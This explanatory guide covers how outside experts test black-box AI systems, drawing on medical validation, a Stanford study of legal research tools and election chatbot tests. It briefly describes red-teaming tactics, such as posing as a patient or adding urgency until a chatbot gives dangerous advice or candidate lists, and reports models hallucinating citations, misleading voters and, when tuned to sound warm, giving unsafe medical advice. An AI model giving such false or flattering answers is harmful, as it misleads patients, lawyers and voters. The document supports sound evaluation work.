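# Testing black-box AI systems from outside with human experts: methods, limits, cost and what becomes of the findings

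## What an external expert assessment is

An external expert assessment is a test of an AI system by people who neither built it nor sell it, and who know its subject well enough to judge its answers. A cardiologist might test a health chatbot, or a tax lawyer might test a program that gives tax advice. The company that builds or sells the system (the developer) usually tests it too, and knows it far better than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside tests as adding to that internal work, not replacing it. But developers may go easy on their own product, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives this concern as a reason to bring in outsiders.

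Suppose a doctor tells a health chatbot about a 58-year-old woman with an aching jaw, nausea and tiredness that came on this morning. The chatbot answers that she probably has a stomach bug and should rest. The doctor would have sent her to hospital to rule out a heart attack.

The doctor knows little more than that, in their opinion, the chatbot got this case wrong. The chatbot might give a better answer on a second try, and another doctor might find the first answer defensible. The error might occur in one in three similar cases or one in three thousand, and nothing on the screen shows why it happened.

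### What the assessor can see

The doctor has black-box access, which means that the assessor (the outside person or body that carries out the test) can only send inputs and see outputs. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, treats the system as a function *f*. The assessor picks inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and observes *f*(*x*₁) to *f*(*x*ₙ), without seeing how *f* produces them. This notation doesn't quite fit a chatbot, which can give different answers to the same input, so each observation is one draw from a range of possible answers.

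*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as letting the assessor read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), watch its activations (the values that pass through the network as it works on an input) and train it further to see what changes. Grey-box access varies in degree, with the developer revealing some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.

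Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including documents, source code, training data, the developer's own test results and conversations with staff. It doesn't depend on how open the model is, so a developer could share its test records and keep the model closed, or do the reverse.

Wider access lets an assessor find things that questions alone tend to miss, such as a harmful ability that only shows after further training. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to state what access the auditors had. When they wrote, publicly known outside assessments of leading models had mostly used black-box access plus a few documents. Access has since widened somewhat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some assessors versions of its models with fewer safeguards and letting several read the model's written-out reasoning,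 neither of which is available to a doctor with an ordinary subscription.

Developers keep secret much of what outsiders can't see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of how much the big AI developers disclose, reports an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from the scoring, because the team made several criteria stricter that year, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

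The rest of the opacity comes from the model's complexity, which partly limits the developer's understanding too. A large model spreads what it has learned over billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Researchers often can't trace how a particular input led to a particular output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the tools for looking inside rely on heavy simplifying assumptions. Publishing the weights doesn't fully solve either the problem of complexity or that of limited disclosure. The weights remain hard to interpret, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, still scored only 32 and 26 for disclosure.

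### Why a system that passed its developer's tests can fail elsewhere

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before health chatbots existed. They build prediction models, which use facts about a patient to estimate a risk, such as the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. In internal validation, they test the model on patients from the same population as the development data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as running the model, unchanged, on different but relevant data that played no part in building it. This has little value unless the new patients resemble the people on whom doctors will use the model.

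A model's performance usually drops on outside data. A common measure is the c-statistic, which is how often the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the illness than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median score was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to tell apart.

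Van Calster and colleagues expect such drops because patients differ from place to place, clinics measure things differently, and all of this changes over time. Differences in measurement can be hard to spot. One team used 17,587 hip X-rays to build a model that detects fractures, and it scored 0.78 on held-back images. When the team compared fractures only with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, build and pain, the score fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital details such as the make of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned a good deal about which scanners and orders tend to go with broken hips, which helps in the hospitals where the X-rays were taken but may be useless elsewhere.

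EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and its estimates became less accurate over time. In British and Irish records from around 2001, it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline over those years. An assessor who looked only at the ranking would have missed that the predicted death rate had become nearly three times the actual rate.

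Newer AI systems show the same pattern. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed only six models, but all six did somewhat worse on independent data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broader review, treats such a decline as the expected result of a change in the data. Many developers never check for it. *From promise to practice* covered more than 220 validation studies in abdominal radiology, and fewer than 20% of them tested the software on outside data.

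Van Calster and colleagues argue that a single good external validation result shows only how a model performed in one place at one time, and they would prefer that no model be called "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that a developer with a large, representative dataset and sound internal checks may not need external validation straight away, and that journals which insist on it encourage small, meaningless studies. External validation can be done entirely on old records, without live patients, as *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* points out.

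A chatbot gives advice in sentences, so an assessor generally needs experts to judge it, but the same reasoning applies. If the test questions were on the public internet when the developer trained the model, the model may have memorised the answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this contamination and recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. These tasks serve the same purpose as new patients.

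### Audits, red teaming, benchmarks and user studies

An audit compares a system with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that an auditor checks whether the product behaves as someone has said it should, and may never examine the wider consequences of its use. The doctor could turn the experiment into a small audit by writing down the criterion that the chatbot should send anyone with possible heart attack symptoms to emergency care, testing the chatbot on a set of stories and publishing the result.

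The method has roots in social science. Cen and Alur cite a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, identical except for the name. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a difference the researchers could measure without knowing how the employers made their decisions.

Red teaming is the deliberate search for bad behaviour by a tester who plays an adversary and changes tactics in response to the system's answers. A red teamer might pose as a nurse, or as a patient who begs to stay at home, and keep going until the chatbot gives dangerous advice. This finds failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. Finding no failures proves little, however. Bengio and colleagues warn that the outcome depends heavily on who is in the team, what access they have and how many rounds of testing they do. OpenAI uses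 a different name, expert probing, for sessions in which specialists try their own realistic tasks and rate how much the model helped. The doctor's experiment looks more like expert probing.

A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of tasks, so it is better for comparing systems than for predicting how they behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed.

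In a user study, the assessor watches people use the system, and these people may leave out details that an expert would include. The doctor's story was a vignette, a short, realistic story used as a test case. A doctor who writes a vignette knows which symptoms count, but a frightened patient might never mention her jaw. An uplift study also compares people who have the AI system with people who have, say, only a web search.

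### Who engages the assessor

The developer often pays the outside experts who assess its system. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that payment never depends on the results. The assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In exchange, they may see models that few others outside the company can see. The drawback is that the company whose product is being assessed has a say in the report. Raji and colleagues warn that such a company can manipulate even the work of a consultant it hired.

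A customer (the organisation that buys and runs the system, such as a hospital) may commission its own test, typically to check that the product meets the contract. Regulators can also test systems, and some laws now require audits, but regulators don't always have the staff or the data. In 2022 Raji and colleagues wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical AI.

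Sometimes nobody commissions the assessment. Academics, journalists and individual experts pick a system and test it. They usually have only black-box access, but they choose what to investigate and don't need a developer to approve the report. Some important findings came this way. For years, the US standards institute NIST regularly tested face recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST began measuring these differences only after an outside study called Gender Shades.

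The terminology is inconsistent. Raji and colleagues note that the work of journalists and academics conventionally doesn't count as an audit, although it often would under the definition above. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hired them and "third-party" if it didn't, while OpenAI uses "third party" for assessors it pays. Readers of an assessment are better off ignoring the label and finding out who paid the assessor and who could withhold the report.

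### Three questions that need different methods

One clear case is enough to show that a failure exists, provided that the wrong answer comes up again when the doctor repeats the test and that other doctors agree it's wrong. The doctor may look for such a case by any means, including red teaming.

**How common is the failure?** A failure rate is the share of answers judged wrong among a defined set of inputs. To measure it, the doctor has to define the set (messages from adults with chest or jaw pain, for example), draw cases from it without favouring the hard ones, and agree with colleagues beforehand on what counts as a right answer. A hunt for failures can't replace this. If the doctor writes the 20 trickiest stories imaginable and the chatbot fails on eight, the 40% reflects the doctor's skill at writing tricky stories as much as it does the chatbot.

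**Is the system fit for a given use?** The answer depends on the setting, even when the failure rate is known exactly. A chatbot that goes wrong in 3% of emergencies might be acceptable as an aid to a nurse who checks every answer, but unacceptable for patients using it alone at night. NTIA lists fitness for purpose first among its audit questions and ties it to the setting in which people will use the system.

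Medical statisticians make the same distinction. Riley and colleagues assess clinical usefulness separately from accuracy, because a model with inaccurate risk figures can still help doctors decide. A model can also be both inaccurate and unhelpful. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes an independent test of the Framingham risk score, which official UK guidance recommended at the time. The score's risk figures were systematically off, and at the treatment thresholds then in use it had no net benefit, meaning the gain from treating the right patients didn't outweigh the harm of treating others needlessly. To judge the chatbot's usefulness in the same way, the doctor would need to know what patients do without it, and would probably have to run a user study.

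An assessment that does more than report a single bad answer follows roughly this order. The assessor picks one claim about the system, arranges access, and recruits experts, who write the test cases and agree on the right answers. Someone then grades the system's responses. The assessor also decides how many tests to run, works out how far the results apply beyond the cases tested, and finds funding for the work. After publication, the developer and its customers decide whether to keep the service running as it is, whether to fix it, and whether to let anyone test the repaired version.

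## Choosing the claim to test and getting access

Companies rarely advertise an AI system in terms an outsider can check. Suppose the developer of the health chatbot promises "trustworthy answers about your symptoms". No test could contradict this, because the developer hasn't specified which symptoms, whose, or how trustworthy. The doctor has to narrow this to a claim such as "when an adult describes possible heart attack symptoms in their own words, the chatbot tells them to get emergency care".

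The narrower claim specifies a task, a group of users and a standard for a right answer. It also covers much less than the developer promised. For example, a chatbot that handles heart attacks well may handle rashes badly.

### Users, standards and comparisons

The choice of users can change the result considerably. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools, using the wording from Google's autocomplete. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An English-only test would have missed the higher failure rate in Spanish.

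Companies and assessors argue most about what standard a claim must meet. In 2024 LexisNexis, the legal database company, advertised its research assistant Lexis+ AI as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is, roughly, something false that a model makes up. LexisNexis seems to have meant only that every link leads to a real document. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a tool could meet this standard by citing the same famous case in every answer. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case decided by another judge. They therefore counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the point. An assessor could test either definition, but a lawyer reading the advertisement probably expects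 the tool to meet the second.

The severity of an error and how easily the user would notice it also matter. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, complains that studies of legal AI count errors without measuring either one. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, but may have to redo the research to discover that the tool left out the decisive case.

The assessor also has to decide what to compare the system with. A company that advertises its tool as "hallucination-free" has set perfection as the standard. Most other claims shouldn't be judged against perfection, since doctors and lawyers make mistakes too. If a company says its tool does a professional's work, the assessor should give professionals the same cases. Williams describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. The study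 recorded which answers the professors thought were better for students but didn't check them against a known standard, so we can't tell from it whether the AI or the professors make more errors.

A buyer will often care more about how the system compares with the tool people would otherwise use, which for someone with chest pain at night might be a web search. Few such comparisons exist in law. Williams mentions a legal aid organisation's general counsel who wanted to know how well AI could deal with clients, found no legal studies of this, and used data from medicine instead.

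The wording of the claim also determines how much evidence the assessor needs. NPR, the US public radio network, ran its own election test alongside its report on IFPG's, which McQue (2026) wrote up in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists when NPR added that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately elicited the response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. That objection matters when testing how often chatbots recommend candidates, but hardly matters when testing a claim that they never do, since a single recommendation would disprove it.

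### Ways of getting access

An ordinary account shows the assessor what the public sees, including the instructions and filters the company has added to its model. But the work is slow, and the company can change the product partway through. Magesh and colleagues pasted each question by hand into a new conversation, and they noticed the tools' answers changing during the study, particularly those of Lexis+ AI.

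The developer interface, or API, lets programmers build a model into their own software. An assessor can use it to send thousands of questions automatically, often to a named and dated version of the model, which makes the test easier to repeat. IFPG had collected 151,872 answers by late October, which would be impractical by copy and paste. But the assessor may not be testing the product that people use, because the company's own app can add instructions, web search and safeguards.

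Some products are sold only to organisations, so the assessor may need to use a customer's licence. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sold its main AI research tool to law firms but didn't make it generally available to universities. Law firms could test the tool, but they might not share the results. Magesh and colleagues mention that the law firm Paul Weiss evaluated a legal AI tool called Harvey and published no figures. A test on one customer's licence also reflects that customer's settings, and the contract may restrict what anyone can publish.

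A customer may also hold records of what the system has already done. Outside researchers have used hospital records to test a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Unlike invented test cases, records show real users and sometimes what happened to them afterwards. But they leave out any question nobody asked the system, and privacy rules may prevent outsiders from seeing them.

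Finally, the developer can grant access to far more than any customer sees, as some AI companies now do for assessors who work inside the company. But the developer can also refuse access, attach conditions or decide when to allow it. Thomson Reuters turned down the Stanford team three times, which shaped the first version of the team's results.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, six researchers from Stanford and Yale, first released their study in May 2024. They examined whether legal research tools had solved hallucination, as their sellers suggested. LexisNexis had made the promise quoted above, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted Westlaw content. Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model answers the question based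 on them. This should reduce hallucination, but the search may return the wrong documents, and the model may misread the right ones, for example by mistaking an argument that the court described and rejected for its ruling.

On 22 March 2024 the team preregistered the study, meaning that they lodged their questions with an outside body before running them. (They had already tried one of the questions.) Preregistration stopped them from picking questions after seeing which ones tripped up the tools. There were 202 in all:

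- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions
- 70 on points that vary between courts or had changed over time
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 that rested on a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels

The researchers graded every answer by hand, using their own legal expertise. An accurate answer was correct and had sources to back it up. An incomplete one was a refusal, or gave no source for its key points. To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them. The final figures include a product that the team could test only later:

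| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | just over 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, appears about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Close to half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated.

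For comparison, the team put the same questions to GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, and it hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. GPT-4 had no legal database to search, and the team had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess. The team may well be right that the legal tools can offer considerable value compared with ordinary keyword search, but they didn't test lawyers using it.

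The first version of the study tested only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. Critics quickly objected that the team had chosen the wrong Thomson Reuters product. Ask Practical Law AI searches guides and templates written by the company's lawyers, whereas Lexis+ AI searches case law. LawNext, a legal technology site, noted that the researchers had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn was describing Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the team hadn't tested. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put one of the study's example questions to the Westlaw tool, and it answered correctly where Ask Practical Law AI had failed.

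The researchers replied that they had asked for the Westlaw tool three times and been refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they ran their questions on it between 23 and 27 May. The critics had been right about the choice of product, but Lambert's single question had been a poor guide to the tool's accuracy. LawNext reported that it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

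Dahn replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, showed about 90% accuracy. He suggested that the Stanford team had used types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. This could be true without undermining the study. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose and state that their figures don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Hard questions are enough to refute a claim that a tool avoids hallucinations, and by Dahn's own figure, roughly one answer in ten is inaccurate. Only the companies know what their customers ask, so an outsider who wanted to check the 90% would need Thomson Reuters to supply a fair sample of customers' questions.

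LexisNexis objected to the definition of hallucination and complained that the researchers had never contacted it. It also said it had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April. The researchers had finished testing the product on 22 April, so their results were soon out of date.

These error rates are now well out of date. A journal published the study in April 2025, but it tested answers from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel released that August. The 17% and the 33% can't be taken as the error rate of any product on sale today.

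The newer evidence doesn't provide a new rate. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases, so it would have passed the narrow test of a "hallucination-free" citation. Williams's 2026 review of the research found only a handful of studies, which measured different things in different ways. One of them, on how well AI systems check citations, found that newer models didn't always hallucinate less than older ones. A New York court rule that took effect in June 2026 lets judges require anyone who uses AI in a filing to understand its "capabilities and limitations", but Williams argues that the evidence they would need to do so doesn't exist.

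### Testing the version people use

The IFPG test prompted a similar dispute about what it had tested. In its October sample, 13.9% of answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave outdated or wrong information on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

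Anthropic responded that IFPG had done part of its research through the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible, because registration deadlines change and a model that can't search the web may repeat an old one. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that two of the company's models searched the web on 92% and 95% of its midterm test questions. These figures don't measure how often the models then answered correctly.

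IFPG answered that it had checked Claude's responses through the developer interface against those on the web and found them comparable. If so, the objection is much weaker. But the comparison was internal, so outsiders have to rely on IFPG's account of it. Anthropic had said only that the safeguards "may" have been off.

AI companies had raised the same objection two years earlier. In early 2024 the news outlet Proof News and a research lab asked election officials and other experts to rate more than 130 answers to voting questions, all obtained through developer interfaces. Meta and Google said their consumer chatbots would do better. The reporters then put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots and published the results in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta's and Google's products now gave safe stock answers that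 sent people elsewhere. ChatGPT and Claude improved on some questions, such as whether a voter may wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas (no), but Claude also linked to a Nevada voting website that doesn't exist.

So the route can matter, but it's hard to tell how much it mattered here. The reporters ran the second test about two months after the first and had shown the companies the questions in between, so some of the improvement may have come from fixes. An assessor who expects this dispute can put the same 50 questions through both routes on the same day, hide the route from the graders and publish both sets of answers. This costs little compared with the main study, and it would have done much to settle the argument between IFPG and Anthropic.

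The assessor should also record exactly what they tested. In its October announcement, IFPG listed products such as "Claude" and "Copilot" without model versions, and promised the full methodology after the election. Another election test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), named the versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran 400 prompts on each of six models. A version number isn't always enough, because the same model can behave differently in different products. A useful record also gives the date, the type of account, the exact wording of each question and whether web search was on.

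### Terms of use and safe harbours

Terms of service may restrict testing even when an assessor has an account. LexisNexis's terms prohibit programmatic access, so testers can't use a script to send questions. Magesh and colleagues give such restrictions as one reason their study used only 202 questions. AI companies' terms also commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, which is a large part of red teamers' work.

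A company that thinks someone has broken its terms can close the account. Around the start of 2024, Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its image generator would reproduce images from well-known films. Testers may also worry about legal action. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, of paying someone to hack its products. The alleged hacking consisted of prompts that OpenAI said broke its terms of use.

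Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for this testing. Because people with bad intentions can also call themselves researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for testers, so that companies don't pick their own critics. It also suggests that suspended researchers should be able to appeal. In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) again called for such protection, as part of a wider system for reporting flaws.

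Europe has since adopted part of this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the findings, if the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' private data. In the US, by contrast, the Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

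The European promise covers only the most advanced models and large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A lawyer checking citations in a research tool, or a doctor testing a health chatbot with heart attack cases, probably can't rely on it. They can ask the company for written permission and risk being refused, as the Stanford team was. Or they can keep to what the terms allow, which may mean typing in every question by hand.

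## Choosing experts and writing test cases that find failures

The doctor now has a claim about heart attack symptoms to test and an account to test it with. The next step is to write test cases, each of which includes an input and whatever a grader needs to judge the answer. The team will miss any failure that no test case triggers, however carefully it does everything else.

### Who should write the cases

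A cardiologist knows which symptoms call for an ambulance, including easily missed ones like an aching jaw, but mostly sees patients whom someone else has already triaged. A nurse on an emergency phone line knows better what callers say in the first half-minute and what they leave out. Neither may know much about how language models fail, for example by agreeing with a user's mistaken theory, so the team also needs someone who has tested them before. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly assigns technical staff to look for weaknesses in the model and domain specialists to judge what would happen in practice. It adds ethicists, and policy experts who can spot conflicts with regulations.

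Specialists can't easily stand in for users. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, asked 24 Americans, half of them progressive and half conservative, to find political comments that an automatic moderation filter wrongly flagged as toxic. Each person wrote some comments for their own side and some while posing as someone from the other side. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the comments, and they accepted those written by someone posing about half as often as the rest. Cardiologists who imitate frightened patients may also write messages that real patients wouldn't send.

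A large panel of experts can also be less experienced than its size suggests. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a set of medical questions reviewed by 160 physicians, 90% of whom were residents (doctors still in specialist training). Residents can probably spot a badly worded question, but they may not have seen many heart attacks whose symptoms resemble those of a stomach bug.

To check independence, the assessor can ask each expert in writing about jobs, fees, shares and research money from the developer over the past few years. The same questions should cover the developer's competitors, because a rival's consultant also has a reason to favor one result. In a narrow field, most good experts will have advised at least one company, so it may be enough to publish the connection and keep that expert away from the final grading.

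The experts should also start by working independently. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), six technology workers each had half an hour to find failures in one of two commercial systems, a question-answering bot and a program that labels text as positive or negative. They created 27 topics for the cases they tried, and only two of these overlapped. If the doctor's experts write their first cases before they meet, they will probably cover far more topics.

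### From one bad answer to a failure mode

The search aims to find failure modes. A failure mode is a recognisable kind of input on which the system does worse than an agreed standard. For the chatbot, the search might go like this:

1. **Explore freely.** The doctor spends an hour typing in whatever comes to mind. The chatbot handles crushing chest pain well but tells the woman with the aching jaw to rest.
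2. **Write down a suspected failure mode**, worded so that it could turn out to be false. The doctor writes: "The chatbot misses heart attacks when the patient doesn't mention chest pain."
3. **Build cases that isolate it.** The doctor writes ten stories without chest pain in which the patient still clearly needs emergency care, and ten similar stories with chest pain.
4. **Vary one feature at a time.** Perhaps the nausea misled the chatbot. The doctor deletes it from the woman's story and changes nothing else. If the chatbot now reliably sends her to hospital, the suspicion needs rewriting.
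5. **Confirm on fresh cases.** A colleague who hasn't seen the earlier stories writes new ones from the description alone, and the doctor records the passes as well as the failures.

Rastogi and colleagues also watched six researchers with long experience of harmful algorithms, who worked in much this way. One found that the text-labelling program had marked "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Researchers can test that guess with new sentences.

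People are tempted to skip the confirmation. Two of the technology workers suspected that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, and they didn't save the sums it got right. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such suspicions are correct. The researchers showed 15 computing students groups of photos, many of which an image-recognition model had got wrong, for instance by missing a train. The students described the kind of photo they thought the model got wrong. The researchers then found enough new photos to check 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the photos that fitted it than on photos of the same object generally. Only 70 descriptions (51%) passed.

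Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos shown were right about as often as those that fitted fewer. The students weren't experts in anything the photos showed, and a cardiologist may guess better about heart symptoms. But a cardiologist can make the same mistake, because a set of failures doesn't show how many similar cases the system handled correctly.

### Techniques for writing cases

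Doctors learn more about a chatbot from cases near the point where the correct advice changes than from an obvious emergency that every chatbot recognises. Suppose a man has had chest tightness for months, but only when he climbs hills, and it goes away when he rests. He should see a doctor soon. If the tightness has started to come on while he is sitting, he needs emergency care. A chatbot that gives the same advice in both cases is wrong in one of them. But experts also disagree most about cases near that point, so they need to settle the right answer before anyone runs the test.

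The two men form a matched pair, two cases that differ in one fact. Sometimes the fact should change the answer, and sometimes it shouldn't. Moving the patient from Leeds to Bristol should make no difference, and adding pain in the left arm should never make the advice less urgent. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) applies such edits to clinical stories, changing the wording or the patient's demographics, removing context or adding conflicting details. The assessor may not need to know the right answer to spot a failure, because if the advice changes with the patient's home town, at least one of the answers has a problem. An expert still has to say which facts ought to matter, as age often does in medicine.

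Some failures appear only when two facts occur together, so changing one fact at a time can miss them. Factorial variation tests every combination. With three ages, two sexes, and a patient who either does or doesn't suggest a stomach bug, the doctor gets 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of one story. The doctor might find that the chatbot goes wrong only when the patient is a woman who suggests a stomach bug. But the number of versions grows quickly with each added fact, and someone has to read them all to remove cases that make no medical sense.

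The stomach bug is an example of misleading context, a plausible but wrong suggestion inside the input. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a fifth-year medical student used published hospital cases to draft 259 next steps that an inexperienced doctor who had missed the diagnosis might recommend. A clinician with at least five years' experience then reviewed them. This care is worthwhile because a chatbot that resists an obviously wrong suggestion has passed only an easy test.

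All these comparisons assume that the chatbot would give the same answer twice, which it may not. The doctor should run each prompt several times, always in a new conversation. If a chatbot sends the woman to hospital in only eight runs out of ten, a single run will probably miss the problem. Unstable results are common among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) examined one set of computer tasks that agents had attempted repeatedly. In about a third of the agent-task pairings, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

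Real patients also don't tell the whole story at once. In a conversation of several turns, the woman might first ask what helps with nausea and mention her jaw only in the third message, or she might argue when the chatbot tells her to go to hospital. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) rates expert review, which can include such conversations, as closer to real-world nuance than benchmarks or automatic grading. But conversations are harder to compare, since each reply affects what the patient would say next. The doctor can limit this variation by deciding beforehand which facts the patient will reveal, and when.

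Finally, the assessor can draw cases from real use, such as phone-line transcripts with the names removed. These include spelling mistakes and irrelevant worries that an expert wouldn't think to add. A representative sample also shows how common each kind of message is, which matters for any overall score. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% on Germany's actual mix. A team that only wants to find failures can ignore how common messages are and concentrate on rare, dangerous ones.

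### What finds more failures

An early experiment found that giving testers a list of things to try helps a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that gives testers a grid to fill in. The rows are language skills, such as handling negation or the order of events. The columns are three types of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and changes that should push it in a known direction.

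Eighteen people with experience of language software spent two hours testing a program that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those who worked unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those who had the list of skills and templates for producing variations wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs. A third group had only the list and found 5.5, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing what to look for. Each group had only six people, though.

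AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, uses a language model to suggest tests. The user starts with a few examples. The model writes dozens of variations, and the software runs them on the system under test. The user then looks at those most likely to have failed and keeps the valid ones, which guide the next round of suggestions. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four Americans with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that left them to write every test.

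Part of the advantage came from small changes that a person might not bother to try. One commercial program correctly marked "I really liked this place" as positive but marked "I really like this place" as neutral. Both experiments used systems that are now obsolete, so we can't infer from them how often current models fail. They also counted failures found in a given time, so a tool that produces tests faster can score well even if each test is no better.

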